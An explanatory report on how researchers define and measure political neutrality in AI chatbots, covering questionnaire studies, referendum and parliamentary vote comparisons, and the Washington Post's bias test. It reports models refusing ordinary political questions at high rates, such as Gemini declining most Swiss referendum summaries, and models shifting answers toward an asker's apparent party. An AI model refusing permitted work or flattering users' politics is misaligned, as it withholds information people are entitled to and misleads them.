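Wikipedia has had a written neutrality standard since 2001. Editors should describe disputes without joining in, attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and give each significant view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. A chatbot that followed this standard would give little or no space to a claim that almost all reliable sources reject, even if half the voters believed it. The standard therefore differs from both treating all views equally and matching public opinion.

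The early policy was less definite about whom to count, allowing writers to weigh views by their support among experts or "among the concerned parties". For a carbon tax, the experts might be economists and the concerned parties might include coal miners, commuters and people in flood zones, so the two methods could give the same view quite different weights.

Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger, who drafted an early version of its neutrality policy, believes that the site's current reliance on sources has destroyed its neutrality. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so editors take a side when they choose among them. He cites the theory that the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory, which editors excluded or labelled a conspiracy theory, although mainstream scientists were seriously discussing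 it by 2021. The example shows that a source-based standard can treat an open question as closed. But Sanger also accepts that no encyclopedia can represent every view, so he too needs a rule for leaving some out.

Wikipedia editors are still debating their neutrality standard. In June 2026, a working group proposed a short common text for Wikipedias in all languages, mainly to help small ones that had no policy of their own (Risker, 2026, *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*). One editor objected that "consensus" often ends in a vote, and that the result varies between Wikipedias.

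The policy is also difficult to turn into a test. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, condensed it into an eight-part definition and had four language models grade articles about 1,394 politicians from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. When the researchers deleted the definition from the prompt and repeated the grading on a sample of 200 articles, about 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The models evidently relied mostly on standards they already had, and the written definition did not make those standards agree.

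### Three kinds of pluralism

Inclusiveness also has competing meanings. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic.

Overton pluralism means showing many views at once. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, Sorensen and colleagues define the window W(x) as the set of all reasonable answers, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if its response covers the whole set. Suppose that W(x) contains four views, and a chatbot presents three of them plus one unreasonable view. Its recall is 3/4, because it covers three of the four reasonable views. Its precision is also 3/4, because three of the four views it presents are reasonable. A tester needs both figures, since a chatbot could reach perfect recall by listing every opinion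 it knows. (OvertonScore, a later measure, records the share of the window that a response covers.)

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A popular mistake can count as reasonable under the second condition. They recognise that a poorly chosen set of reasonable answers can mislead users, and suggest that the model state how much support each answer has.

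Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully adopt a perspective on request. For example, a model asked for a libertarian view of carbon taxes gives one that follows from libertarian principles. Developers have to decide which perspectives to allow, and a perspective defined too broadly can produce stereotypes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism. Mirroring a user's politics can therefore pass as both pluralism and an approximation of neutrality, even if the user never sees an opposing view.

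A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This is useful for simulating an opinion survey, but it does little for someone who asks a chatbot a single question, because they may see only one view.

For a single answer, inclusiveness is closest to Overton pluralism, but it also requires that the people who hold each view accept how the answer describes it. An answer that describes one side of the abortion debate as wanting to control women and the other as indifferent to human life would cover both positions, but few people on either side would accept its description of their own.

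### Accuracy, relevance and completeness

An answer is accurate if its statements are true, and relevant if they bear on the question. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of the budget should go to schools and gets the true but irrelevant reply that school education serves children aged 5 to 18. Completeness depends on what the user needs to understand. Someone deciding how to vote on a carbon tax needs to know its main costs and benefits, but probably not how customs officers would apply it to imported steel. An accurate, relevant answer can still mislead by omission, for instance if it mentions the rebate households will receive but not the rise in their heating bills.

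Researchers outside the US have also separated these qualities. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study of eight chatbots by experts in 15 countries, treats neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone as separate dimensions.

To judge accuracy, a tester has to separate factual questions from value questions. Whether a carbon tax reduces emissions is a factual question, while whether people should pay more now to protect later generations is a value question that no measurement can settle. Most political questions contain both, and Stray and colleagues point out that facts and values influence each other, since people's values affect which sources they trust and learning about a policy's consequences can change their values. A chatbot can still report the evidence on the factual parts of a question and describe the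 competing views on the rest.

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. It is a mistake about evidence, so it can't occur on a pure question of value. The best-known examples are in news coverage of climate change. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites research in which giving sceptics disproportionate space in news reports led readers to think scientists agreed less. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found that repeating a sceptical claim made it more believable, in samples where at least 90% of participants accepted that humans are changing the climate. Neither finding comes from chatbots, but a chatbot that repeats a false claim for the sake of balance could plausibly have the same effect.

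Sanger rejects the whole concept of false balance, which he sees as a way to "pick winners and losers" regardless of how many people hold each view. His criticism is strong when someone applies the term to a dispute about values or to an unsettled scientific question, such as the origin of COVID-19. It is much weaker for well-established facts, because the number of people who believe a claim is poor evidence that it is true.

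### A question about carbon taxes

Suppose a user asks, "Do carbon taxes work, and should we have one?" If "work" means cutting emissions, the first half is factual. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) brought together studies of what happened where governments put a price on carbon, and most of those studies found that emissions fell. The second half depends largely on values. Here are four invented answers.

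A neutral but empty answer:

> Carbon taxes are a complex and widely debated subject. Supporters and opponents both raise important points. It is worth consulting a range of sources and thinking about what matters most to you.

An accurate but one-sided answer:

> The answer to both questions is yes. Most studies of existing carbon prices have found that emissions fell. A carbon tax makes polluters pay for damage they now impose on everyone else, and the government can return the money to households. Your country should adopt one.

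An inclusive but misleading answer:

> Supporters of carbon taxes say that the taxes cut emissions and that polluters should pay for the harm they cause. Opponents say that the taxes have no effect on emissions and punish people who have to drive to work. The evidence is about equally strong on both sides.

An answer that does well on all three qualities:

> Most studies of existing carbon prices have found that emissions fell, though by varying amounts. A carbon tax also raises fuel and heating bills, which can hit poorer households hardest unless the government returns the money. Whether to have one depends on your priorities. Supporters think that polluters should pay for the harm they cause and that we owe future generations a stable climate. Opponents think it unfair to charge people who have no alternative to driving, or to raise costs at home while other countries pollute freely. Some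 people who want lower emissions would rather use regulation or subsidies.

The empty answer contains no false statements, expresses no opinion on the tax and treats both sides identically, but it gives the user no information about carbon taxes and describes nobody's view. The one-sided answer would pass a fact-check because its factual claims are true, but it leaves out the higher bills and opponents' views. Its recommendation would also match majority opinion if most of the public favoured the tax.

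The misleading answer is harder to catch. It gives each camp a sentence of similar length and describes the motorists' complaint in a way that opponents would accept. Its fault is the false balance in its last sentence. A tester who checked only for expressed opinions and equal space would give full marks to this answer, the empty one and the one that does well on all three qualities.

### When the qualities conflict

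The fullest answer is about three times as long as the empty one, yet it still leaves out people who want a much higher tax and people who object to any new tax. Each added view makes the answer more inclusive, but beyond some point the user has to search for the part that matters. Stray and colleagues note that including one group's perspective can also lower another group's approval.

Informing people can also change their opinions. A user who learns that carbon prices have cut emissions may come to support a carbon tax, and one who learns how the tax affects heating bills may come to oppose it. A tester who defined neutrality as having no effect on opinion would count both changes as failures, even though both users understand the issue better.

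How to judge an answer also depends on the request. If someone asks for a speech in favour of a carbon tax, a one-sided answer is a reasonable start, and adding the opponents' case would make the speech worse. To judge whether the chatbot is even-handed, the tester also needs to request a matching speech against the tax.

The hardest conflict is between accuracy and acceptability. Opponents of carbon taxes who are convinced that the taxes never reduce emissions may prefer a misleading answer to an accurate one. The accurate answer would then lower a score based on approval but raise one that weighted views by their support in reliable sources. The US executive order requires both truthfulness and neutrality, so an agency that relies on approval ratings may have to decide whether to mark a chatbot down for a true statement that one side dislikes.

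## Evidence from political questionnaires

Much of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from political questionnaires. These questionnaires are suitable if neutrality is defined as the midpoint between the parties, but they can't measure whether a model helps both sides equally well or informs its users.

### From an answer to a position on an axis

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a website launched in 2001. It contains 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four possible replies from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. Respondents receive two coordinates between −10 and +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

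To score a model, the tester first decides which of the four replies the model chose. This is simple if the output is "agree", but to classify a paragraph of prose, the tester needs a rule or a second model. Some testers ignore the text and use the probability that the model assigns to each option. The reply then adds points on one of the two axes.

The exact points assigned to each answer are proprietary, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed them in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitted an equation to all but 50 of the results. The equation predicted those 50 almost perfectly. Only 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate, while 43 affect the social one, and a proposition about monopolies affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic proposition moves the economic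 coordinate by 1.11 points on average, so a model that did this on nine of them could cross half the scale.

Treating the total score as a measure of ideology requires several assumptions. The model must respond to the meaning of each proposition, not its wording or the order of the answer options. Its answers must fit together roughly as a voter's do, or their sum has no clear meaning. The propositions must also cover the political issues that matter to users, which is doubtful for a test that has hardly changed since 2001. Finally, zero must represent some political centre, but Debevc and colleagues see no reason to think that it matches the average opinion of any present-day public.

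### How a web quiz became a research instrument

A blog post reported ChatGPT's results on political questionnaires in December 2022, and academic papers followed within weeks. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 papers that had used the Political Compass on language models by February 2024. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only three checked whether rewording or reordering the test changed the result. Researchers adopted the test largely for practical reasons, and still use it for them. A survey comes with a fixed set of items, very short answers and a ready-made scale (*Templated or fully synthetic?*, 2026). *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a consistent basis for large comparisons, while accepting that fixed choices leave out much of what a model might say.

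Ten of the 12 papers used prompts intended to make the model pick one of the four options. Röttger and colleagues instead showed ten models each proposition and the four options without telling them to choose. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one only 75.8% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides, but it refused outright in only six. A tester who forces a choice therefore misses how the model usually responds, which many users would call neutral.

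In one study, researchers put increasing pressure on chatbots to answer a political questionnaire, ending with a warning that the tester would lose their job and the tester's grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers, and the Llama 2 models stopped complying once the threats began. The prompt therefore partly determines which models receive a score at all.

To study the effect of wording, Röttger and colleagues took the two most compliant models and changed only the opening question, for example from "What is your opinion on the following proposition?" to "What is your view…?" GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. GPT-3.5's two most distant results were (−1.5, −1.9) and (−3.2, −4.4), and Mistral's were about as far apart. Both gaps are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's 2020 chart.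 This also raises doubts about the chart, which places the two candidates less than three points apart on a 20-point scale.

Finally, the researchers asked the models to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts on the same propositions. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in these texts, and Mistral did the same on 23. About two-thirds of the changes on economic propositions were from left to right, and most changes on social ones were towards the libertarian end. No proposition changed from disagreement to agreement, so part of this shift may reflect how the test words its propositions rather than different political views.

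These results weaken claims about a model's exact position more than claims about its direction, because both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every rewording of the multiple-choice test. The writing prompts also required a clear stance, so they too suppressed balanced answers. The wording experiment covered two models, both now old. Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models in the way people use them and limiting each claim to the setting tested.

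### A measure based on the World Values Survey

Another response to the same problems was to build a better questionnaire. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, objected that the makers of the Political Compass have published little about how they wrote or tested it. Some of its propositions are loaded, and others, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things", have little to do with politics. Faulborn and colleagues instead took statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and ran both sets for comparison.

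They also defined bias in a way that allows for a model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads. For each political side, they subtract the share of that side's statements that the model disagrees with from the share it agrees with. The overall score is:

bias = (net agreement with the right − net agreement with the left) / 2

The bias score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, a net agreement of +0.5, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, a net agreement of −0.3. Its bias score is (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4. A model that agrees with 90% of the statements on both sides scores zero, as does a model that always answers neutrally, so a score near zero has more than one possible cause.

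The researchers had GPT-4 write a paraphrase and a political opposite of each statement, and combined each of the three versions with ten ways of putting the question. With 89 statements, 11 models and three runs, this produced 88,110 responses. Most were free text, which a trained classifier labelled as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. To limit errors, the researchers dropped the responses on which the classifier was less confident, about a third of the data.

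No model scored clearly on the right. Models trained to follow instructions were further left than the base models they were built from, but even the most slanted was far from the extreme. GPT-4 was close to the centre. The Political Compass exaggerated the overall lean of GPT-3.5 and the cultural lean of several other models, but for one Falcon model the two questionnaires gave the same result.

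Two answers from GPT-3.5 show how questionnaires can place the same model differently. It agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. The first answer is scored as right-wing and the second as left-wing, although both concern public support for people in need. The two questionnaires also rank models differently. Kendall's tau between them is 0.6 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones, which implies that roughly one pair of models in five changes order on the cultural scale and one in seven on the economic scale.

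Although the World Values Survey is better established, it may not measure chatbots' political lean more accurately. Its designers validated it on people, and two of the paper's authors decided which statements were left-wing. The study tested models from 2023 and early 2024. Still, it shows that the size of a model's measured lean can depend on the questionnaire even when researchers average over 30 versions of each item.

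### Stable scores on an uncertain axis

Newer models give steadier answers. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar online tests, SapplyValues and 8Values, ten times each. Nearly all the models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass. Seven of the 26 also took the tests with ten different openings, adapted from those of Röttger and colleagues. On the five axes reported, differences between models accounted for 90% to 98% of the variation in scores, and the choice of opening for less than 2%.

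That second figure covers only shifts that all seven models share. If a wording moves one model left and another right, the effect goes into the remainder, which is between about 1.5% and 8%. The shares also depend on how much the seven models differ from one another. Even so, the scores rank the models reliably.

Sakhawat and colleagues then used Campbell and Fiske's method to compare scales that are supposed to measure the same thing. They aligned the scales so that a positive correlation means agreement.

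| Scales compared | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| Political Compass economic and 8Values economic | 0.92 |
| Political Compass economic and SapplyValues economic | 0.91 |
| Political Compass social and 8Values authority | 0.74 |
| Political Compass social and SapplyValues authority | 0.03 |
| Political Compass social and SapplyValues progressivism | 0.72 |
| Political Compass social and 8Values progressivism | 0.64 |
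| 8Values authority and 8Values progressivism | 0.73 |
| 8Values authority and SapplyValues authority | −0.19 |

The economic scales agree closely. The social axis of the Political Compass, which runs from libertarian to authoritarian, is strongly related to cultural progressivism but almost unrelated to the SapplyValues authority scale. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that, for language models, the axis reflects cultural values more than attitudes to authority. The test could therefore label a model "libertarian" for its answers about religion and sex, even if its other answers do not oppose a powerful state.

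The table could also mean that the SapplyValues authority scale may be the faulty one, since the social axis does agree with the authority scale in 8Values. But the 8Values authority scale correlates just as strongly with progressivism, so this agreement doesn't show that the Political Compass measures authority either. On both readings, tests with very stable results differ in what they measure.

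A model's questionnaire position also did not significantly predict its errors in classifying news articles. The 26 models read the headlines and opening paragraphs of 1,063 articles and rated each from far left to far right. As a group, they recognised far-left articles more accurately than far-right ones. With 26 models, the analysis could easily miss a modest effect, and the reference labels described whole news outlets instead of single articles.

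Research on models' personalities has produced similar results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 items written for language models and found that the models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour only on verbosity. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports often failed to predict how models ranked on a trait, even in scenarios derived from the self-report statements. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reported somewhat more favourable results. Models' answers to detailed questions predicted their behaviour in the same session about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs, but for some tasks the link vanished across sessions.

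### When a score near zero means nothing

Debevc and colleagues used their reconstructed scoring rule to find out how a model scores when it ignores the propositions. A model that answers at random will score near the centre on average, but one that always picks the first option will score 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis, even though it has expressed no view. The researchers varied the order of the options and the letters or numbers attached to them to cancel the error caused by always picking the same option.

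One study tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 configurations, which also varied the instructions and covered 14 languages. Exactly half of the smallest Gemma model's answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as would be expected from random answering, compared with about 70% for the largest Gemma model. The smallest model's scores were close to zero on both axes, which could be mistaken for centrism. A near-zero total can therefore come from moderate answers, from strong answers that cancel out, or from a model that cannot do the task.

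When the Qwen models reasoned and wrote an answer before choosing an option, they scored about 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than in plain multiple choice. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly, so these figures are rough. The economic shift is the opposite of the one Röttger and colleagues found, so free writing doesn't seem to move models in a consistent direction.

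In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), four or five of the ten pairwise rankings among five models reversed when the test was in Spanish or French instead of English. Changing the language typically moved a model's score by only 0.5 to 0.8 points on a 20-point scale, but that was enough to reorder models with close scores. Scores may also depend on who the model infers is asking, as *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues.

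### Questionnaires and referendums in Switzerland

Switzerland allows a more direct test of what a questionnaire predicts, because its citizens vote on specific proposals several times a year. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss questionnaire with the same models' votes on real referendums.

The questionnaire, Smartvote, helps voters find candidates who share their views. Barmettler used 67 of its 75 policy questions, such as whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament. "Yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. To score agreement between a model and a party, Barmettler averaged the squared differences between their answers, divided by 100 and subtracted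 the result from 100. If a model's answer is "yes" and a politician's is "rather yes", the difference is 25 and agreement on that question is about 94. If the politician's answer is "rather no", agreement is about 44.

Barmettler queried 72 models and kept 66. Four of the six excluded models had refused more than a quarter of the questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 83.6%. When one of the 66 gave no usable answer to a question, Barmettler scored the response as 50, the midpoint, but the models' overall left-of-centre position did not depend on that choice. All 66 clustered to the left of the average member of parliament, whether they came from China or the West.

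In the second test, nine leading models voted on 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, each model received the short German summary from the official voter booklet and had to answer yes or no. Gemini refused 98% of the time, so Barmettler compared only the other eight models' votes with the parties' official recommendations.

Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and calculated, for each model, a rank correlation (rho) between a party's place in that order and the model's agreement with it. A rho of −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote but +0.34 on the referendums, where the models agreed most with the centrist and centre-right parties. Between Smartvote and the referendums, agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats and 33 with the Greens, but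 by only 6 with the centre-right FDP. Rho rose for all eight models (p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with eight). None of the individual referendum correlations was statistically significant, so the positive average doesn't show a lean to the right.

Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has stated costs. Grok and Mistral fit this explanation especially well. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most changes will disagree with them more, whatever its politics.

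The comparison changed several things at once, though:

| | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Policy questions with arguments for and against | Short official summaries |
| Possible answers | Four | Two |
| Benchmark | Answers of individual politicians | Party recommendations |
| Average rho (eight models) | −0.77 | +0.34 |

Barmettler acknowledges that the change in answer scale explains part of the fall in agreement, and relies instead on the change in direction. That is reasonable, but the contrast between principles and concrete policies is less clear than the paper's title suggests, because a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is quite concrete.

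The models' answers may also reflect memorised results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority in 97.9% of the referendums, and its training text may have included the results. Barmettler argues that memorised results would not explain which parties a model agrees with. But a model that almost always sides with the winners will agree most with whichever parties win most often, so GPT-5.4's agreement with each party largely reflects how often that party won. Models did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release, which is evidence against memorisation, but these comparisons involved few votes.

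The study also found no significant correlation between how far left the models were on Smartvote and how far left they voted in the referendums (rho = −0.25, p = 0.55). With eight models, that result is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one. The models' Smartvote positions were also very similar, which makes any correlation hard to detect. The result doesn't support using Smartvote to predict referendum votes, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

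Refusals further complicated the referendum test. Gemini refused to answer nearly every time it was given a brief summary in German, but only 13% of the time when given the full booklet text. Mistral refused 42% of the time when given brief summaries in Romansh, Switzerland's least spoken national language. Both the questionnaire and the referendums can be scored only where models answer, so each test covers a somewhat different selection of their behaviour.

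### Votes in three parliaments

If concrete proposals made models centrist, parliamentary motions should have the same effect. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and told models to vote for or against what remained. (In Spain the models could also abstain.)

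In all three countries, the models' votes agreed most with those of left-wing and green parties and least with those of conservative and far-right ones. When the researchers used political scientists' ratings of the parties to place the models on a common map, the models fell around the centre-left. The Dutch results were more moderate on social issues, where the models were closer to centrist and mildly traditional parties than to progressive ones. Rewording the prompt changed some votes, mainly those of smaller models, but not the overall pattern.

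In another experiment, the researchers added a party's name to each motion without changing the text. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini supported motions less when they were attributed to right-wing parties. Llama 2 supported motions more when they were attributed to almost any party. Because the proposal stays the same, these changes in support are stronger evidence of partisan treatment than agreement rates are.

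Concreteness alone doesn't easily explain why the Swiss and parliamentary studies differ. Barmettler tested flagship models from 2025 and 2026, whereas Chen and colleagues mostly tested small or older ones, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The proposals also differed, since a referendum is often about changing the law, while a motion may only call on the government to act. A model that tends to say yes will agree with parties that support many motions, and one that tends to say no will agree with parties that oppose change. To distinguish these tendencies from ideology, researchers need to analyze votes on left-wing and right-wing proposals separately, as Barmettler did for Grok and Mistral.

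Atkinson (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 Germans and asked which party each should vote for. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that matches voters to the nearest party, and almost never recommended the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW. For most respondents, the advice would still have improved the match between their views and their party. The study covers only one model and one country, but few people would have predicted its result from a left-leaning questionnaire score.

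### Combining several measures into one score

Since each method has its own faults, a researcher might average several of them. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, did this for 20 conversational models with four measures:

- how closely a model's vocabulary matches that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress;
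- whether its policy recommendations lean left or right;
- how positively it writes about 290 left-wing and right-wing public figures;
- its average position on three political questionnaires, including the Political Compass.

Rozado converted each model's results on four measures of political bias to z-scores, meaning distances from the average model in standard deviations, and took the mean of the four. Conversational models leaned left on average on each measure, which is better evidence of a general lean than any single questionnaire provides. Rozado also checked the vocabulary measure on articles from 48 news outlets, where it correlated 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' bias.

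The four measures are only partly independent. Three of them analyse the same body of generated text, and GPT-4o mini graded both the policy recommendations and the tone towards public figures, so any bias in that model affects both measures.

The average can also hide differences between models that matter to users and buyers. Suppose one model scores −1 on all four measures, and another scores −4 on its treatment of public figures and 0 on everything else. Both average −1, but the first leans mildly on every measure, while the second writes about politicians in an unusually partisan way. With z-scores, zero represents the average of the models tested, not a neutral answer, so a model could move closer to zero just because the tester added models that were more slanted.

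Rozado ranks Gemma 1.1 2b, a very small Google model, as the least biased of the 20. Raw models not yet trained to follow instructions scored as even less biased, though Rozado warns that their often incoherent text may have weakened the measurements. A similar problem may also have improved Gemma's score, given how Debevc and colleagues' smallest model reached the centre. Rozado also notes that a different mix of methods might change the ranking. A buyer would therefore learn more from the four separate results than from their average.

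## Experiments that change the instructions, the asker or the language

A political questionnaire usually tests a model with one set of instructions, an anonymous asker and one language. Researchers can instead keep the political question fixed and change one of these conditions. If the answers change by more than random variation would explain, the score depends partly on the test conditions and may not apply under different ones.

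### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of six models that spread widely online. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, researchers designed the questions and Kevin Schaul wrote the article. The Post limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, then sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

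| Model | Developer | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% |
| Arya | Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in the other 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave far more left-only answers than right-only ones.

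The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, in which case one answer changes a score by more than three points. If the questions are a sample from a larger pool of political questions, GPT-5.5's 80% is compatible with a true share of roughly 63% to 90%, and the test can't show that Claude and Grok differ.

The scoring also rewards any answer that presents two sides, whatever the question. When asked whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy, so only its answer could count as balanced. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, in which case presenting a second side may create false balance.

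### A replication with other instructions

A critic of the test reran it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With the Post's instructions, the results were similar to the originals (38.0% left-only answers for Claude). The critic then removed the word limit, then the whole system prompt, and finally the questions that set a mainstream position against a fringe one.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
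|---|---:|---:|
| The Post's original test | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The system prompt contained no political instructions. It set limits on length and reading level, and barred the model from writing in the first person, mentioning the prompt or giving "the essay" a title. When the critic tested these sentences separately, the one about the title appeared to matter more than the one about reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests a text that argues for one side. The difference was within the margin of error, but few testers would think to check the wording of an instruction about titles.

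Companies can use the same sensitivity to make their products more balanced. The Hoover Institution summarises research in which a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived.

A balanced answer can fit within the word limit. On the death penalty, "Opponents say it risks executing innocent people and does not deter crime; supporters say it gives murder victims' families justice" takes 20 words, and Gemini gave similarly balanced answers to nearly every question. A tight limit shows what a model leaves out when it can't include everything, which matters to people who ask for a one-sentence answer but not much to those who read four paragraphs. The Post's result is therefore evidence about very short answers, and the Post was wrong to present it as the chatbots' general behaviour. The version without a system prompt also isn't quite what the public sees.

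### Whether removing questions is fair

The final step in the replication changed the questions as well as the instructions. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured its left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured its right-leaning one. This removed, for example, questions on whether to conquer territory for resources and whether to ban labor unions. Most Republicans would reject the "right-leaning" answer to both, so a chatbot's rejection of those answers is little evidence of bias against Republicans.

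The choice of questions made a large difference. Judging from the percentages, the critic collected 150 answers from each model and kept 95, which fits keeping 19 of the 30 questions, each asked five times. Without a system prompt, the removed questions accounted for 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers and all 14 of Claude's.

But by removing the fringe questions, the critic also changed what the test measures. The Post's test measures whether a chatbot argues both sides of any question researchers give it. The reduced test measures whether it argues both sides of disputes in which each party's position has substantial support among its own voters. The reduced test is closer to measuring neutrality between the parties, but it depends on opinion polls and changes as opinion does. It also leaves out a view held by 25% of Republicans, so someone who wants chatbots to represent minority opinion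 could reasonably object. It might be better to keep the fringe questions and add matching ones where the left-leaning answer is unpopular, such as whether to abolish private property. A chatbot that argued only against conquest and only against abolishing private property would be treating the two fringes alike.

Claude's 0% is also less conclusive than it looks. Repeating a question shows how consistent the model is but doesn't add topics. Finding no left-only answers on 19 questions is compatible with a model that gives them on up to about 15% of such questions.

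The critic also scored the 95 answers more strictly, using two newer language models as graders. An answer could now count as leaning left even if it mentioned both sides, for instance if it favoured the left's arguments or dismissed the right's. By this standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat left, although only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments substantive consideration. For Claude, the figures were 29.5% and zero. The graders also judged each answer's overall position. They placed 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, most of them moderately so, and rated 81.1% of Claude's even-handed.

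GPT-5.5 is left-leaning in 80%, 15.8% or 72.6% of its answers, depending on the instructions, questions and scoring rule. The 15.8% figure counts answers that leave out the other side, so it is close to a measure of inclusiveness. The 72.6% figure counts answers that favour a side, which is closer to what most people mean by neutrality but relies more on the graders' judgment. For ordinary use, the strict scoring of unrestricted answers is probably the most informative. It confirms the direction of the Post's finding for GPT-5.5, but not the claim that the model usually presents only one side.

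### When the asker names a party

Most testers tell the model nothing about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel of the University of Amsterdam investigated whether models guess who it is. Language models often adapt their answers to the user's apparent views, a tendency called sycophancy, so a guess about the asker could affect the score.

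The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 in April 2026. They used the 62 propositions of the Political Compass, 25 questions from a political quiz by the Pew Research Center, and about 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of American adults. First they asked every question with no introduction. Then, under six conditions, they asked both questionnaires and the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans. One condition was again the default, with no introduction. In another, the prompt began, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." A third replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". The experiment produced 30,990 responses in total.

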